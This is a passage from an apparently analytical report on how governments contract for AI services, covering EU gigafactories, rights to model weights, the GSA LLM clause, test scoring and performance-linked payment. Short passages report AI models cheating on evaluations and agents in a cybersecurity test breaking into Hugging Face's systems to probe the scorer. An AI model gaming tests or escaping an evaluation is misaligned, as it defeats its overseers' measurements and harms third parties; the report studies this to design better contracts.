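The Commission's July 2026 tender uses the second option. Open Future explains that the private partners have to finance the facility up front, but know that public buyers will provide part of their revenue once it is working. Hart doubts that private finance justifies such partnerships, since few borrowers can raise money as easily as a government that can tax. A better reason here is that the consortium bears more of the risk if the facility opens late or doesn't work.

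The regulation relies on vetoes, rather than ownership, to protect the public interest. The consortium needs approval from a public governance body before it can change the facility's ultimate owner, move critical assets out of the EU or significantly change the facility's strategic purpose. It also needs approval for access agreements with foreign entities that might threaten the EU's security or autonomy. But the consortium still decides anything that the regulation and the hosting agreement leave out, which could matter when it chooses customers. The tender allows the largest cloud companies to be major early customers, and the services they provide from the site may be exempt from some of the sovereignty conditions. Open Future worries that the firms most able to fill a gigafactory are the American companies that Europe wants to depend on less.

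The regulation also gives the EU no general claim to the weights of models that customers train at a gigafactory. But it lets the EU give free access time to European projects that develop advanced open models, and those models must then be widely available to public authorities. An authority could therefore get a copy of the weights without owning the computers or the developer.

The EU's offer of public money for AI gigafactories has been slow to attract bids. It plans up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion from the EU and member states and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Only €1 billion of the EU's own €5 billion is committed so far, and the rest depends on its next long-term budget. Bids were originally due on 12 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner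 in charge, called the delay very regrettable and said member states had asked for more time to arrange finance and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). By the end of November, the deadline for the larger sites was 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

Some bidders doubt the business model. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's anonymous interviews, says few companies want to rent computers to train their own models. The tender requires capacity to be split evenly between training and running models, but the interviewees put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running. They also object that the public share is based only on the cost of the AI chips, not on buildings,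 staff or electricity. These sources may be hoping for better terms, but Deutsche Telekom has similar doubts about the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

Spain's public-private consortium includes two governments, a bank, a construction company, a telecoms operator and the AI company Multiverse Computing. A Nordic and Baltic consortium consists of Telia, Nokia, two cloud providers and a maker of power systems. Most of these organisations are better placed to supply a data centre than a leading AI model.

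### Computers without weights

An authority that owns the data centre can decide who enters the building, keep the logs and, if necessary, turn off the power, but it can't make the developer provide a model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, warn that the provider of a closed model, one whose weights it keeps to itself, can restrict, degrade or end the service. A ministry that owned its computers would then have no suitable model to run on them.

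The ministry could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but such a model can still come with conditions. Abecassis and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, whose licence prohibits most military uses.

Their own proposal is a form of allied partnership, in which middle-ranking powers develop a model together. Each country would pay for its own use, because the cost of running a model rises with the number of users. The partners would share the cost of training, which is the same however many countries use the model. They project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, so ten equal partners would pay $660 million each. That covers only one run, and the partners would have to keep paying for new ones to stay competitive. They would also have to agree on who could sell the model, which could be difficult if one of them had a large AI industry.

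### Rights to change the model

Even if the authority has the weights, it also needs a contract that lets it change them. The American military has owned aircraft but still depended on the manufacturers to maintain them because it lacked similar rights. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The report found that the Army and the Air Force lacked the rights to technical data that they needed to change their maintenance plans for several weapon systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft.

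According to Trope, the Pentagon usually asks for the rights it needs to install, operate and maintain equipment and to train people to use it. These rights don't usually include the right to upgrade the equipment, so the original manufacturer could often count on getting that work without competition. In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes to help its buyers avoid such problems.

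An authority can negotiate for several levels of rights to an AI system. The most basic is the right to use the model over a network. A stronger licence lets the authority run a copy on computers of its choice, and the next level lets it modify that copy or hire another firm to do so. The highest level is full ownership. American defence contracts also have an intermediate category, government purpose rights, which allows the government to modify software and share it with other contractors for government work while the developer keeps the commercial market. This may be a good compromise for a ministry, which avoids paying for exclusivity. But a right to modify the model's weights doesn't include the training data and code, and without them another firm can adjust the model but can't easily build its successor.

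### Weights without staff

To use its rights, an authority also needs staff who can load the weights onto the right computers, maintain the serving software, keep intruders out and notice when the system behaves strangely. Training a new model takes scarcer skills, and few ministries could expect to recruit leading researchers more successfully than Meta. Abecassis and colleagues suggested in November 2025 that Meta had struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few of them, despite its abundant data and computing power.

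Economists disagree about what this implies for ownership. In the standard theory, as summarised by Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016), an asset that only one party can use productively should belong to that party, because owning it would give nobody else any power. If only the developer can make the weights useful, the ministry would gain no power by paying to own them. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, conclude that public goods should instead belong to whoever values the benefits more, whether or not that party is the main investor.

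Both arguments have some force here. A general-purpose model with thousands of commercial customers is hardly a public good, which weakens the case for the ministry to own it, though a version adapted to the ministry's records and rules is closer to one. If the ministry employs people who can run a copy, or can hire another firm that has them, it no longer needs the developer to run the daily service. A ministry that can't find such people would gain little by insisting on a copy, even one held in escrow.

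### Whether the firm that trains a model should run it

If an authority has a copy of the weights, it could hire one firm to supply the model and another to run it. Hart analyses this choice for prisons. A builder can invest i in a better building, which raises the public benefit by β(i) and lowers running costs by γ(i). As in the 1997 model, it can also put effort e into shortcuts that save c(e) and do damage b(e), and the contract can't specify i or e. Here Hart assumes the shortcuts do more harm than good. Society does best when β′(i) + γ′(i) = 1 and e = 0.

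If a separate firm will run the prison, the builder gets a fixed price and gains nothing from lower running costs, so it doesn't try to improve the building (i = 0) and takes no shortcuts (e = 0). If the same firm builds and runs the prison, it keeps the savings and invests until γ′(i) = 1 and c′(e) = 1. It builds a better prison, though not as good as it should be, and takes too many shortcuts.

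In an AI contract, the developer might spend money during training to make the model more reliable and easier to run. It might also train the model to give short, superficial answers because they use less computing power. The following amounts are hypothetical and are in millions of dollars over five years.

| What the developer does | Cost | Running costs saved | Change in value to the public | Net result |
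|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model more reliable and easier to run | 2 | 5 | +4 | +7 |
| Trains it to give superficial answers | 1 | 3 | −6 | −4 |

A developer that will also run the system does both, because each saves the developer more than it costs, and the net result is +3. A developer that only supplies the model does neither, and the net result is 0. Combining the jobs is better in this example, but would be worse if the superficial answers did more than $9 million of damage.

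The authority could do better than either result with a more precise contract. If it could measure the quality of the answers and penalise superficial ones, a combined contract would yield the full +7. If it could instead specify how reliable and easy to run the model must be, separate contracts would yield the same. Hart therefore recommends combining the jobs when the service is easier to specify than the facility, and separating them when the facility is easier. He guesses that prisons and schools belong in separate contracts and that hospitals may suit combined ones. Partnerships that include treating patients have an uneven record, which gives some reason to doubt his guess about hospitals.

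By this reasoning, the developer could run its own model for translation or routine form checking. For advice on sensitive cases, separate contracts would be better if the authority could specify the model well. The authority can test a fixed copy before accepting it, but tests miss rare failures, and it has to test again after each update. Hart's economic model also leaves out what each firm knows. A developer understands its model's weaknesses better than an outside operator would, but has more reason to hide them.

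Separate contracts also depend on several firms competing to run the facility, and a developer may refuse to give its best model to a competitor. A ministry that wants an independent operator may therefore have to choose an open-weight model. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that open models trail closed ones by about three months for some capabilities and more than six months overall. That delay would hardly matter for checking forms, but it could matter a great deal for defending a government network against attackers who have the newest models.

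## Specifying the service and testing it

The contract has to state what service the authority is paying for, whoever owns the model. Its output specification lists the required results. Some requirements for an AI service are as easy to check as the temperature of a classroom, but others can only be estimated, and a few can't be checked at all. Before drafting a requirement, the authority should ask how it would prove a breach.

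### Writing the output specification

Uptime, response time and the location of data all leave records, so a court can settle a dispute over an outage by checking the logs. Error rates, refusals and resistance to misuse are harder to prove because a tester can try only some of the millions of different requests the system could receive. For a few important requirements, such as that the system will never work against the people supervising it, no existing test could justify a certificate.

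The hypothetical ministry might write one requirement of each kind as follows. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| | Provable from records | Estimated from a sample | Impossible to certify yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Officials can get an answer at any time | The system applies the published rules correctly to claims | The system does not evade or deceive the people monitoring it |
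| Measure | Share of minutes in which a standard request gets a full answer within 10 seconds | Share of answers that differ from the decision of officials who have not seen them | Number of confirmed attempts |
| Threshold | At least 99.5% a month | No more than 2% a month | Zero, though meeting it does not prove the system safe |
| Sampling method | One request every minute, day and night | 500 live claims a month, chosen at random | Every alert from the monitoring software, plus staged opportunities to misbehave |
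| Tester | The ministry's own software | Two officials working separately, with a third if they disagree | Independent specialists with access to the logs |

The availability requirement allows 216 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. It also needs to specify which model must respond, because otherwise the contractor could switch to a smaller, worse model during busy periods and still meet the target. A requirement on data location should similarly cover backups and support staff who log in from abroad.

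The accuracy requirement needs more care because it is tested on a sample. In a monthly sample of 500 claims, a 2% limit allows 10 errors. A system with a true error rate of exactly 2% will exceed that limit by chance in about 42% of months, while a system with a true rate of 3% will still pass about one month in nine. The contract therefore has to state which side has the burden of proof. At 95% confidence, the ministry would need to find at least 16 errors to show that the rate is above 2%, and the contractor would need a sample with no more than 4 to show that it is below 2%. With 5 to 15 errors, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. A larger sample would narrow the range of inconclusive error rates but cost more.

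Small groups of users need their own samples. If 2% of claimants use a minority language, a sample of 500 claims will include only about 10 of theirs, too few to show whether they get worse service. Rare failures are even harder to detect. A system that passes 3,000 tests without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. If the ministry makes a million requests a month, that rate could mean 1,000 serious failures a month.

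An average failure rate is also a poor measure of resistance to misuse, because attackers look for the weakest point instead of choosing requests at random. The ministry could instead specify how much effort the system must withstand. For example, it might require that four specialists working for two weeks be unable to make the system reveal another claimant's records. The contract needs to limit unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, since a contractor could reduce harmful answers by making the system refuse anything doubtful.

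When nobody can certify a result, the contract has to regulate how the system and the contractor behave. The ministry can limit what the system may do, require the contractor to report warning signs, and give investigators access to the logs. The ministry also needs the power to stop the system on suspicion, because the harm may already be done by the time there is proof.

### The American standard clause

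The United States now has a standard clause that covers part of this. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, issued clause 552.239-7001 on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA introduced it as a class deviation, a change to an agency's purchasing rules that comes before formal rulemaking. Such a change lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Officials may add the clause to existing contracts if they give the contractor something in return.

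The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model (LLM) is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. An LLM is an AI model that generates text in response to requests. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots, document tools and agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps, among the products covered. The clause generally doesn't apply if the contractor uses an LLM only for its own internal work. When the clause applies, it overrides the contractor's conflicting commercial terms, including those that users accept by clicking a button.

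Much of the clause is about protecting data, but several of its provisions affect how well an authority can enforce an output specification. The clause doesn't replace that specification.

**Human oversight and traceability.** The contractor must provide "commercially reasonable means" for officials to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If the system works through intermediate steps, officials must be able to see a summary of the steps it records, but they have no right to an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), explicitly required the summary to show how the system chose between models and why. This would let a ministry notice if its contractor was sending difficult cases to a cheaper model. Since the final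 requirement covers only recorded steps, an authority should require the system to record which model answered.

**Accuracy.** The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Because this is mainly a duty to try, a poor test score doesn't prove a breach if the contractor worked carefully. An authority that needs a particular error rate has to add it to its own order.

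The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may also suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The broader power helps with requirements that nobody can certify, because officials don't have to prove a failure before acting. But a ministry with no other way to process claims will hesitate to use it.

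**Notices.** The contractor must report a material violation of GSA's AI contracting clause within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. It also has 72 hours after discovering a security incident that may affect government data to report it, and must then give daily updates until it resolves the problem. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the contractor must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, and must report an outside supplier's announcement that it is withdrawing a model within five business days.

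The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. Officials could therefore use a worse version for a week before hearing about it, which is one reason to have a separate procedure for accepting new versions. Deadlines that start when the contractor learns of a problem also favour contractors that don't look hard for problems. Self-reporting had already worked badly under the Private Finance Initiative.

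The government owns its data and any custom developments made for it, while the contractor keeps the underlying model. The contractor may not train models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the definition of government data no longer includes metadata and logs, which the March draft had covered. Logs are often the best evidence of what a system did, so the contract should explicitly give the authority access to them.

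**Exit.** The contractor must let the government export its data in open or standard formats and move to another service. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the data and custom developments, including the weights of any model it has adapted for the government, unless the official in charge of the contract directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential information, but if the official forgets to give that instruction, the contractor must delete an adapted model that the government paid for and may want to keep.

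If the government terminates an order because the contractor is at fault, the contractor may have to pay the costs of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. For the hypothetical ministry, this limit would be $150 million if it bought all five years in one order, but only $30 million if it placed a separate order each year. The number of orders could therefore matter as much as the percentage.

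### What changed between March and October

GSA published two drafts before the final clause. The first, in March, covered AI systems in general. GSA narrowed it in June after strong industry objections (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final version is narrower still in most respects.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use | LLM must be a material feature, with government data going directly into it or coming out |
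| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must maximise use of LLMs from US-incorporated firms | Contractors must maximise use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Separate clauses for four types of supplier | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow "Unbiased AI Principles" | Contractor must ensure that it follows the principles | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
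| Cost of removing the system | Contractor pays reasonable costs after certain terminations, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests based on the contractor's own policies. GSA narrowed the licence in June, during a wider argument about who decides how government AI is used.

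Contractors' most persistent objection was that many of them don't control the model they sell. BSA, a software industry association, argued that most of the duties concern measures only the original developer can take. For example, a firm that adds a claims-processing screen to somebody else's model can't retrain that model or investigate its safeguards. Bruce Andrews of the chip maker Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop.

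GSA largely adopted that principle for subcontractors, but the main contractor remains responsible for the whole service. This is reasonable for the government, which has no contract with the developer and needs one firm to answer for failures. But it doesn't give the contractor any more control over the model, so some contractors will probably charge extra for the risk or stay out of the market. An authority that hires the developer directly avoids most of this problem.

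The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in the June draft but wanted a phased timetable and relief for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). The final clause gave it only part of this. Contractors don't have to pass on the rules about foreign control to developers of fully open models, who publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Developers who publish only the weights aren't exempt.

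Procurement specialists objected instead that the drafts left important terms vague. A critique in Lawfare argued that the June draft set restrictions before defining their boundaries. Commercial AI contracts typically let a provider keep information about how customers use its system and draw general lessons from it. The draft restricted this without defining "government usage context", so it was unclear which information the restriction covered. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed a test at a public session in July, and the final definition resembles it. The definition covers information that exists because the government used the system and that reveals how the government works or supports inferences about its nonpublic activities. The government and the provider could still disagree about whether a particular log does either.

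Tillipman was also pleased that GSA had removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", which she considered technically and contractually unworkable. An executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow those principles, and contractors must still provide related documents and test methods on request. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects to testing for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that people could interpret very differently. A contractor can't prepare for a test if it doesn't know what counts as a failure, and officials could use a vague test to punish a firm they dislike.

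### Why test results are weak evidence

Even a precise requirement can produce a dispute if the contract doesn't specify how to score the test. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, could complete about half the time. They were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

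The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's test result. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, succeeding honestly 45 times, failing honestly 35 times and cheating 20 times. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 56% if the tester discards those attempts, and 65% if cheating counts as success. The same 100 attempts therefore fall below the 50% mark under the first rule and above it under the other two.

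If the hypothetical ministry required a system that could handle 24-hour tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail on METR's lowest estimate and pass on the other two. If the ministry instead set 24 hours as a safety limit, above which the system needed stricter controls, the contractor would prefer the lowest estimate. A court could not settle the dispute by examining the model, because the parties would be disagreeing about what they had agreed to measure. Twenty-four hours is also beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

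Cheating can also extend to systems outside the test. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

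This matters for contracts because a test score is useful only if it reflects how well the system does its job. A system that exploits the scorer may score highly without being any better at assessing claims, even if nobody at the contractor intended to cheat. The incident also shows that testing can harm people unconnected to the contract. Before testing a powerful system, the authority and contractor should agree on who keeps it isolated, who can stop the test and who pays for any damage.

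### Making the tests more reliable

An authority can keep its test questions secret so that the contractor can't train the model on them. GSA's March draft is a useful template. It let the government run its own tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", required the contractor to supply the necessary tools, and let the government keep its questions and methods confidential. Testing a version other than the deployed one would reveal much less about the service.

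A test is hard to keep secret if it runs on the contractor's computers. The authority can mix test cases with ordinary requests, forbid the contractor to look for them, and replace them regularly. But a contractor that loses money over a secret test will want to check the result. A neutral expert could examine the disputed test cases in confidence and decide whether the scoring was fair.

The authority should also choose and pay the tester, because a tester that hopes for more work from the contractor has a reason to be lenient. A rival developer has a reason to be harsh, so an independent research centre may be a better choice if it has enough skilled staff and access to the system's logs. The tester should report every unusual result, including cheating, as well as the final score, since METR's three figures were more informative together than any one of them would have been alone.

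Checking live work is probably the best protection against a system that performs well only in tests. For the accuracy requirement above, two officials would each decide the same 500 claims without seeing the system's answers. At 20 minutes a claim, that takes about 333 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time employees. This is a modest cost for a contract worth $10 million a month. But officials make mistakes too, and some errors become visible only when a claimant appeals. Live samples will also miss most rare failures, so the ministry still needs someone to try to break the system.

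Both sides should agree on the scoring rules before they sign the contract. The rules have to specify the version of the system, the tools it may use, the number of attempts it gets and the computing power it can use on each. They should also define what counts as an error, how to treat missing answers, and which side an inconclusive sample counts against. Cheating should normally count as failure when the test measures accuracy. But if the contract sets a safety limit on what the system can do, the authority should use the highest credible estimate of its abilities, because a system that succeeds by breaking the rules may still be dangerous.

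The authority and the developer can publish the test rules while keeping the questions secret. They should also try the whole procedure on the current model before signing, when they can still correct an ambiguous rule without either side losing a payment. Some disputes will arise over behaviour that nobody foresaw, so the contract should name an expert to decide them quickly and should let the authority suspend the system in the meantime.

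## Linking payment to performance

Most long service contracts let the authority pay less when tests or records show that the service fell short, and some let it pay more when the service is good. These adjustments work well for outages and ordinary errors but much less well for rare disasters, because the harm can be hundreds of times larger than anything the authority can deduct.

### Calculating a month's payment

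The *Public-Private Partnership Availability Payment Concessions Model Contract Guide* (Guiny, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2016) explains to American highway authorities how to calculate availability payments. The contract sets a maximum payment, and the authority subtracts an amount for each failure, though the payment can't fall below zero.

On a highway, the deduction for a closed lane depends on where and when the closure happens and how long it lasts. The authority divides the annual fee by the number of hours in a year, then multiplies by weights for the stretch of road and the time of day. An AI contract could use a similar formula for each month:

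P = M − (M ÷ H) × (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂) − V

P is the payment, M is the maximum fee and H is the number of hours in the month. The hours of outage are h₁ during office hours and h₂ at other times, with weights w₁ and w₂. V is the total deduction for poor quality.

The hypothetical ministry's maximum monthly fee is $10 million, or $13,889 an hour in a 30-day month of 720 hours. The 220 office hours each have a weight of 2.5 and the other 500 hours each have a weight of 0.34. The weighted hours also add up to 720, so the contractor would lose the whole fee if it provided no service all month.

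Suppose the system is down for 9.6 hours on one working day, and the contract allows only 3.6 hours of outage a month. In the highway contracts, a fault that the contractor doesn't repair by the deadline counts from the moment it began. If the ministry adopts a similar rule, all 9.6 hours count, and with the weight of 2.5, the contractor loses 24 hours' pay.

In the same month, officials find 18 errors in their sample of 500 claims. They need at least 16 to show that the system missed its accuracy target. The error rate is 3.6%, which is 1.6 points above the 2% limit. If the ministry handles 40,000 claims a month, that means about 640 more wrong answers than the limit allows, and each one costs $200 to correct.

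| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fee | | $10,000,000 |
| Outage | 9.6 × 2.5 × $13,889 | −$333,333 |
| Missed accuracy target | 640 × $200 | −$128,000 |
| Payment | | $9,538,667 |

The deductions take less than 5% of the fee but almost half of the contractor's $1 million profit, because its costs are still about $9 million. A contractor will usually work hard to avoid losing that much again. But if deductions regularly exceed 10% of the fee, the contractor loses money and may cut back on work that the ministry can't see.

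Guiny and colleagues consider the size of the deductions one of the hardest parts of the contract to get right. An authority can't simply set them high enough to scare the contractor, because courts in many American states won't enforce a deduction that isn't a reasonable estimate of the loss. Many contracts include a ratchet, which raises the deduction if a failure recurs or the contractor is slow to fix it. Some let the contractor earn deductions back through later good performance, or waive them during the first year while both sides learn the system. In an AI contract, the waiver needs a fixed end date, because if it restarted with every new version of the model, the contractor might never face a deduction.

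### Failure points

Some failures do the authority little immediate harm but suggest that the contractor is managing the service badly. Highway contracts penalise these with points, like those many countries use for driving licences. The contract lists minimum standards and the maximum number of points for breaching each one, and often gives the contractor time to fix the problem first. As points build up, the authority can deduct money, inspect more often at the contractor's expense, or demand an improvement plan, which might include replacing managers or subcontractors. If the failures are systemic, it can terminate the contract.

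The ministry might give 2 points for a missed accuracy target, 3 for late logs and 10 for an incident that the contractor failed to report. With 10 points in a year, the contractor would have to pay for extra inspections. With 20 it would have to replace its project manager, and with 30 the ministry could terminate the contract. The penalty for concealing an incident has to exceed the penalty for the incident itself, or the contractor will do better to conceal it. Guiny and colleagues note that contracts often treat a failure to report as a major breach for this reason, since the authority relies largely on the contractor to monitor itself.

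The threat of termination is weak if the ministry has no other way to process claims. The contractor will know this and may treat 30 points as the start of a negotiation.

### Award fees

An award fee depends on the authority's judgement instead of a formula. The US Department of Energy pays most of its laboratory operators this way, on top of their costs. According to the National Academies' *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Defense Environmental Cleanup Activities* (2021), the total fee consists of a base fee and a performance fee, which can include objective and subjective parts. An authority could use the subjective part to reward conduct that is hard to measure, such as how openly a developer cooperates with investigators.

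Officials rarely withhold much of the fee. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the operator of Idaho National Laboratory received an average of 96.25% of its available fee from 2017 to 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department's laboratory and site operators generally received more than 90% from 2006 to 2016. An operator received half or less only three times. An earlier GAO review found that, under one of the department's scoring systems, an operator could have received up to 84% of an award fee for work that did not meet expectations.

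High scores may reflect good work, but they also leave little money at stake. If half of the hypothetical developer's $12 million annual profit were an award fee, and its scores always fell between 85% and 95%, the difference between its worst and best year would be $600,000, or 0.5% of what the ministry pays it.

### Shared savings and payment by result

With shared savings, the contractor proposes a cheaper way to provide the service and keeps part of the money saved. This gives it less incentive to cut costs than a fixed fee, under which it keeps all of its savings. The weaker incentive can be useful if cheaper methods also reduce quality.

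In the earlier example based on Hart and colleagues' model, a contractor that kept every dollar of savings left the two sides together $2 million worse off. If it keeps only half, it spends $1 million, saves $4 million and does $3 million of damage, for a net gain of zero. If it keeps a quarter, it chooses the best level of effort, and the net gain is $0.25 million. In general, the contractor's share should equal what remains of each dollar saved after subtracting the value of the lost quality. To apply this rule, the ministry needs to inspect the contractor's accounts and have a reasonable idea of the damage. Developers may resist the inspection because it would reveal what their models cost to run.

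Payment by result ties the fee to an outcome instead of availability. The ministry could pay $250 for each claim the system closes, which would come to the same $10 million a month for 40,000 claims. The contractor would then earn as much from a change of address as from a disputed disability claim, and would prefer to work on the address changes. Paying more for difficult claims would help, but would also give the contractor a reason to label claims as difficult. The contractor would also lose $250 whenever the system passed a doubtful case to an official, even if that was right.

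### Why stronger incentives can make a service worse

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard analysis of this problem. They considered an agent with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for measured work leads the agent to put more effort into it, partly by putting less into the other tasks.

Suppose the authority can measure task 1 but not task 2. B is the value of the contractor's work to the authority, and B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on each task. C is the cost of effort to the contractor. If the contractor doesn't mind risk, the best payment for each unit of measured work is:

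α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of effort on task 1 raises the cost of an extra unit on task 2, and C₂₂ is how quickly that cost rises with effort on task 2. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort the contractor takes away from task 2 for each unit it adds to task 1. If a unit of measured work is worth $100 and displaces one unit of unmeasured work worth $80, the authority should pay $20 for it. If the unmeasured unit is worth $100 or more, the authority should pay no bonus. If the contractor dislikes risk, the best payment is even closer to zero, and it shrinks as the measure becomes less reliable.

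A ministry buying an AI service might be able to measure usage but not safety. Suppose the developer would assign ten engineers to the ministry for a flat fee and doesn't mind how they divide their time. Their work is worth $40,000 a month times the number of engineers making the system more useful, times the number making it safer. With five on each task, the monthly value is $1 million. If the ministry adds a payment for each request, the developer might assign twelve engineers but put them all on increasing usage, and the value falls to zero. The effect is less extreme in real services, because a developer has other reasons to care about safety, but it goes in the same direction.

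Developers often charge for use of their commercial models by the amount of text processed. A contractor paid this way earns more if the system gives long answers, seldom refuses requests, or is used by officials for tasks it shouldn't be used for. Engineers who read logs and investigate strange behaviour bring in no revenue and may reduce it by restricting the system.

The ministry could pay a flat fee for a normal range of usage and only the contractor's running costs for anything above that. Extra requests would then not change the contractor's profit, so it would have no reason to encourage or discourage them. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure. The people who monitor the system for danger should therefore have fixed pay and no usage targets, and the ministry may do better to employ them itself.

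### When the penalty is too small

Even well-designed deductions are limited, because contracts often cap their total. Guiny and colleagues explain that a cap gives the contractor a steadier income and reassures its lenders. But it also makes very large accidents cheap for the contractor, because deductions stop once they reach the cap.

Suppose the ministry's contract caps deductions at $3 million, and the developer can save $0.5 million a month by skipping a safety check. Without the check, the monthly chance of an accident that does $500 million of damage rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. This adds $6,000 a month to the developer's expected penalty, but $1 million to the expected harm. A developer that considers only the contract will skip the check, even though the check prevents twice as much expected harm as it costs.

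To make skipping unprofitable, the penalty after an accident would have to be at least $250 million ($0.5 million ÷ 0.002). That is 25 months of fees and more than four times the developer's total profit from the contract. Hardly any developer would accept that penalty in a contract of this size. A large company might lose that much business from other customers after a serious accident, but only if those customers found out who was at fault. That risk would give it a reason to be careful. Claims from people harmed by the system could also add to what an accident costs the developer.

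The same $3 million penalty deters the developer much more if the ministry imposes it for the skipped check instead of the accident. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance each month of noticing, the expected penalty is $750,000, which is more than the developer saves. Even a one-in-six chance would cancel the saving. The contract should explain how the ministry arrived at $3 million, so that a court can see it as an estimate of loss. Each month without the check adds $1 million of expected harm, and several months may pass before anyone notices. But this approach covers only the precautions that the ministry thought of and has the staff to inspect.

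### Fees that depend on safety

The Department of Energy has used a version of this approach for decades. Its clause 970.5215-3, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), lets officials take back fees a laboratory operator has earned if it breaks the contract's rules on safety or classified information. According to the Federal Register (1999), the department introduced the clause's forerunner in 1999, partly to stop operators from compromising safety to meet their other targets. The department's *Solicitation provision and contract clauses* requires the current version in management and operating contracts.

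| Degree of failure | Reduction in fee | Safety example | Security example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26–100% | A breach that could be expected to cause a worker's death or serious injury | Failing to report promptly the loss of top-secret information |
| Second | 11–26% | Not following the approved safety system | Creating a risk that secret information will leak |
| Third | Up to 11% | Not correcting problems that inspectors have documented | Not fixing known weaknesses in time |

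Officials first decide how much of the fee the operator has earned. The contracting officer then classifies any failure and decides how much to reduce the fee, without needing the operator's consent. The officer must consider mitigating factors, such as how much control the operator had over the event and whether it reported the problem itself. If the operator has already received more than it is due, it must return the excess immediately.

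An AI contract could borrow two features of this clause. The clause covers dangerous conduct that hasn't yet hurt anyone, including some near misses, so officials can act before an accident. It also lets them cut the fee for a safety failure even if the operator did its other work well. A ministry might treat disabling the system's monitoring as a first-degree failure, and leaving a known weakness open for a month as a third-degree one.

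Under the clause, total reductions still can't exceed the fee earned for the period. At a national laboratory, that fee is roughly the operator's profit, since the department reimburses the operator's costs separately. The hypothetical ministry pays costs and profit in one sum, so its contract would have to specify whether the percentages apply to the profit or the whole payment. A 26% cut would be $260,000 if applied to a month's profit, but $2.6 million if applied to the month's whole payment.

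### The Los Alamos fee cut

The best-known test of the clause began on 14 February 2014, when a drum of nuclear waste burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum improperly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015), 21 workers received low doses of radiation. The accident closed the repository for years.

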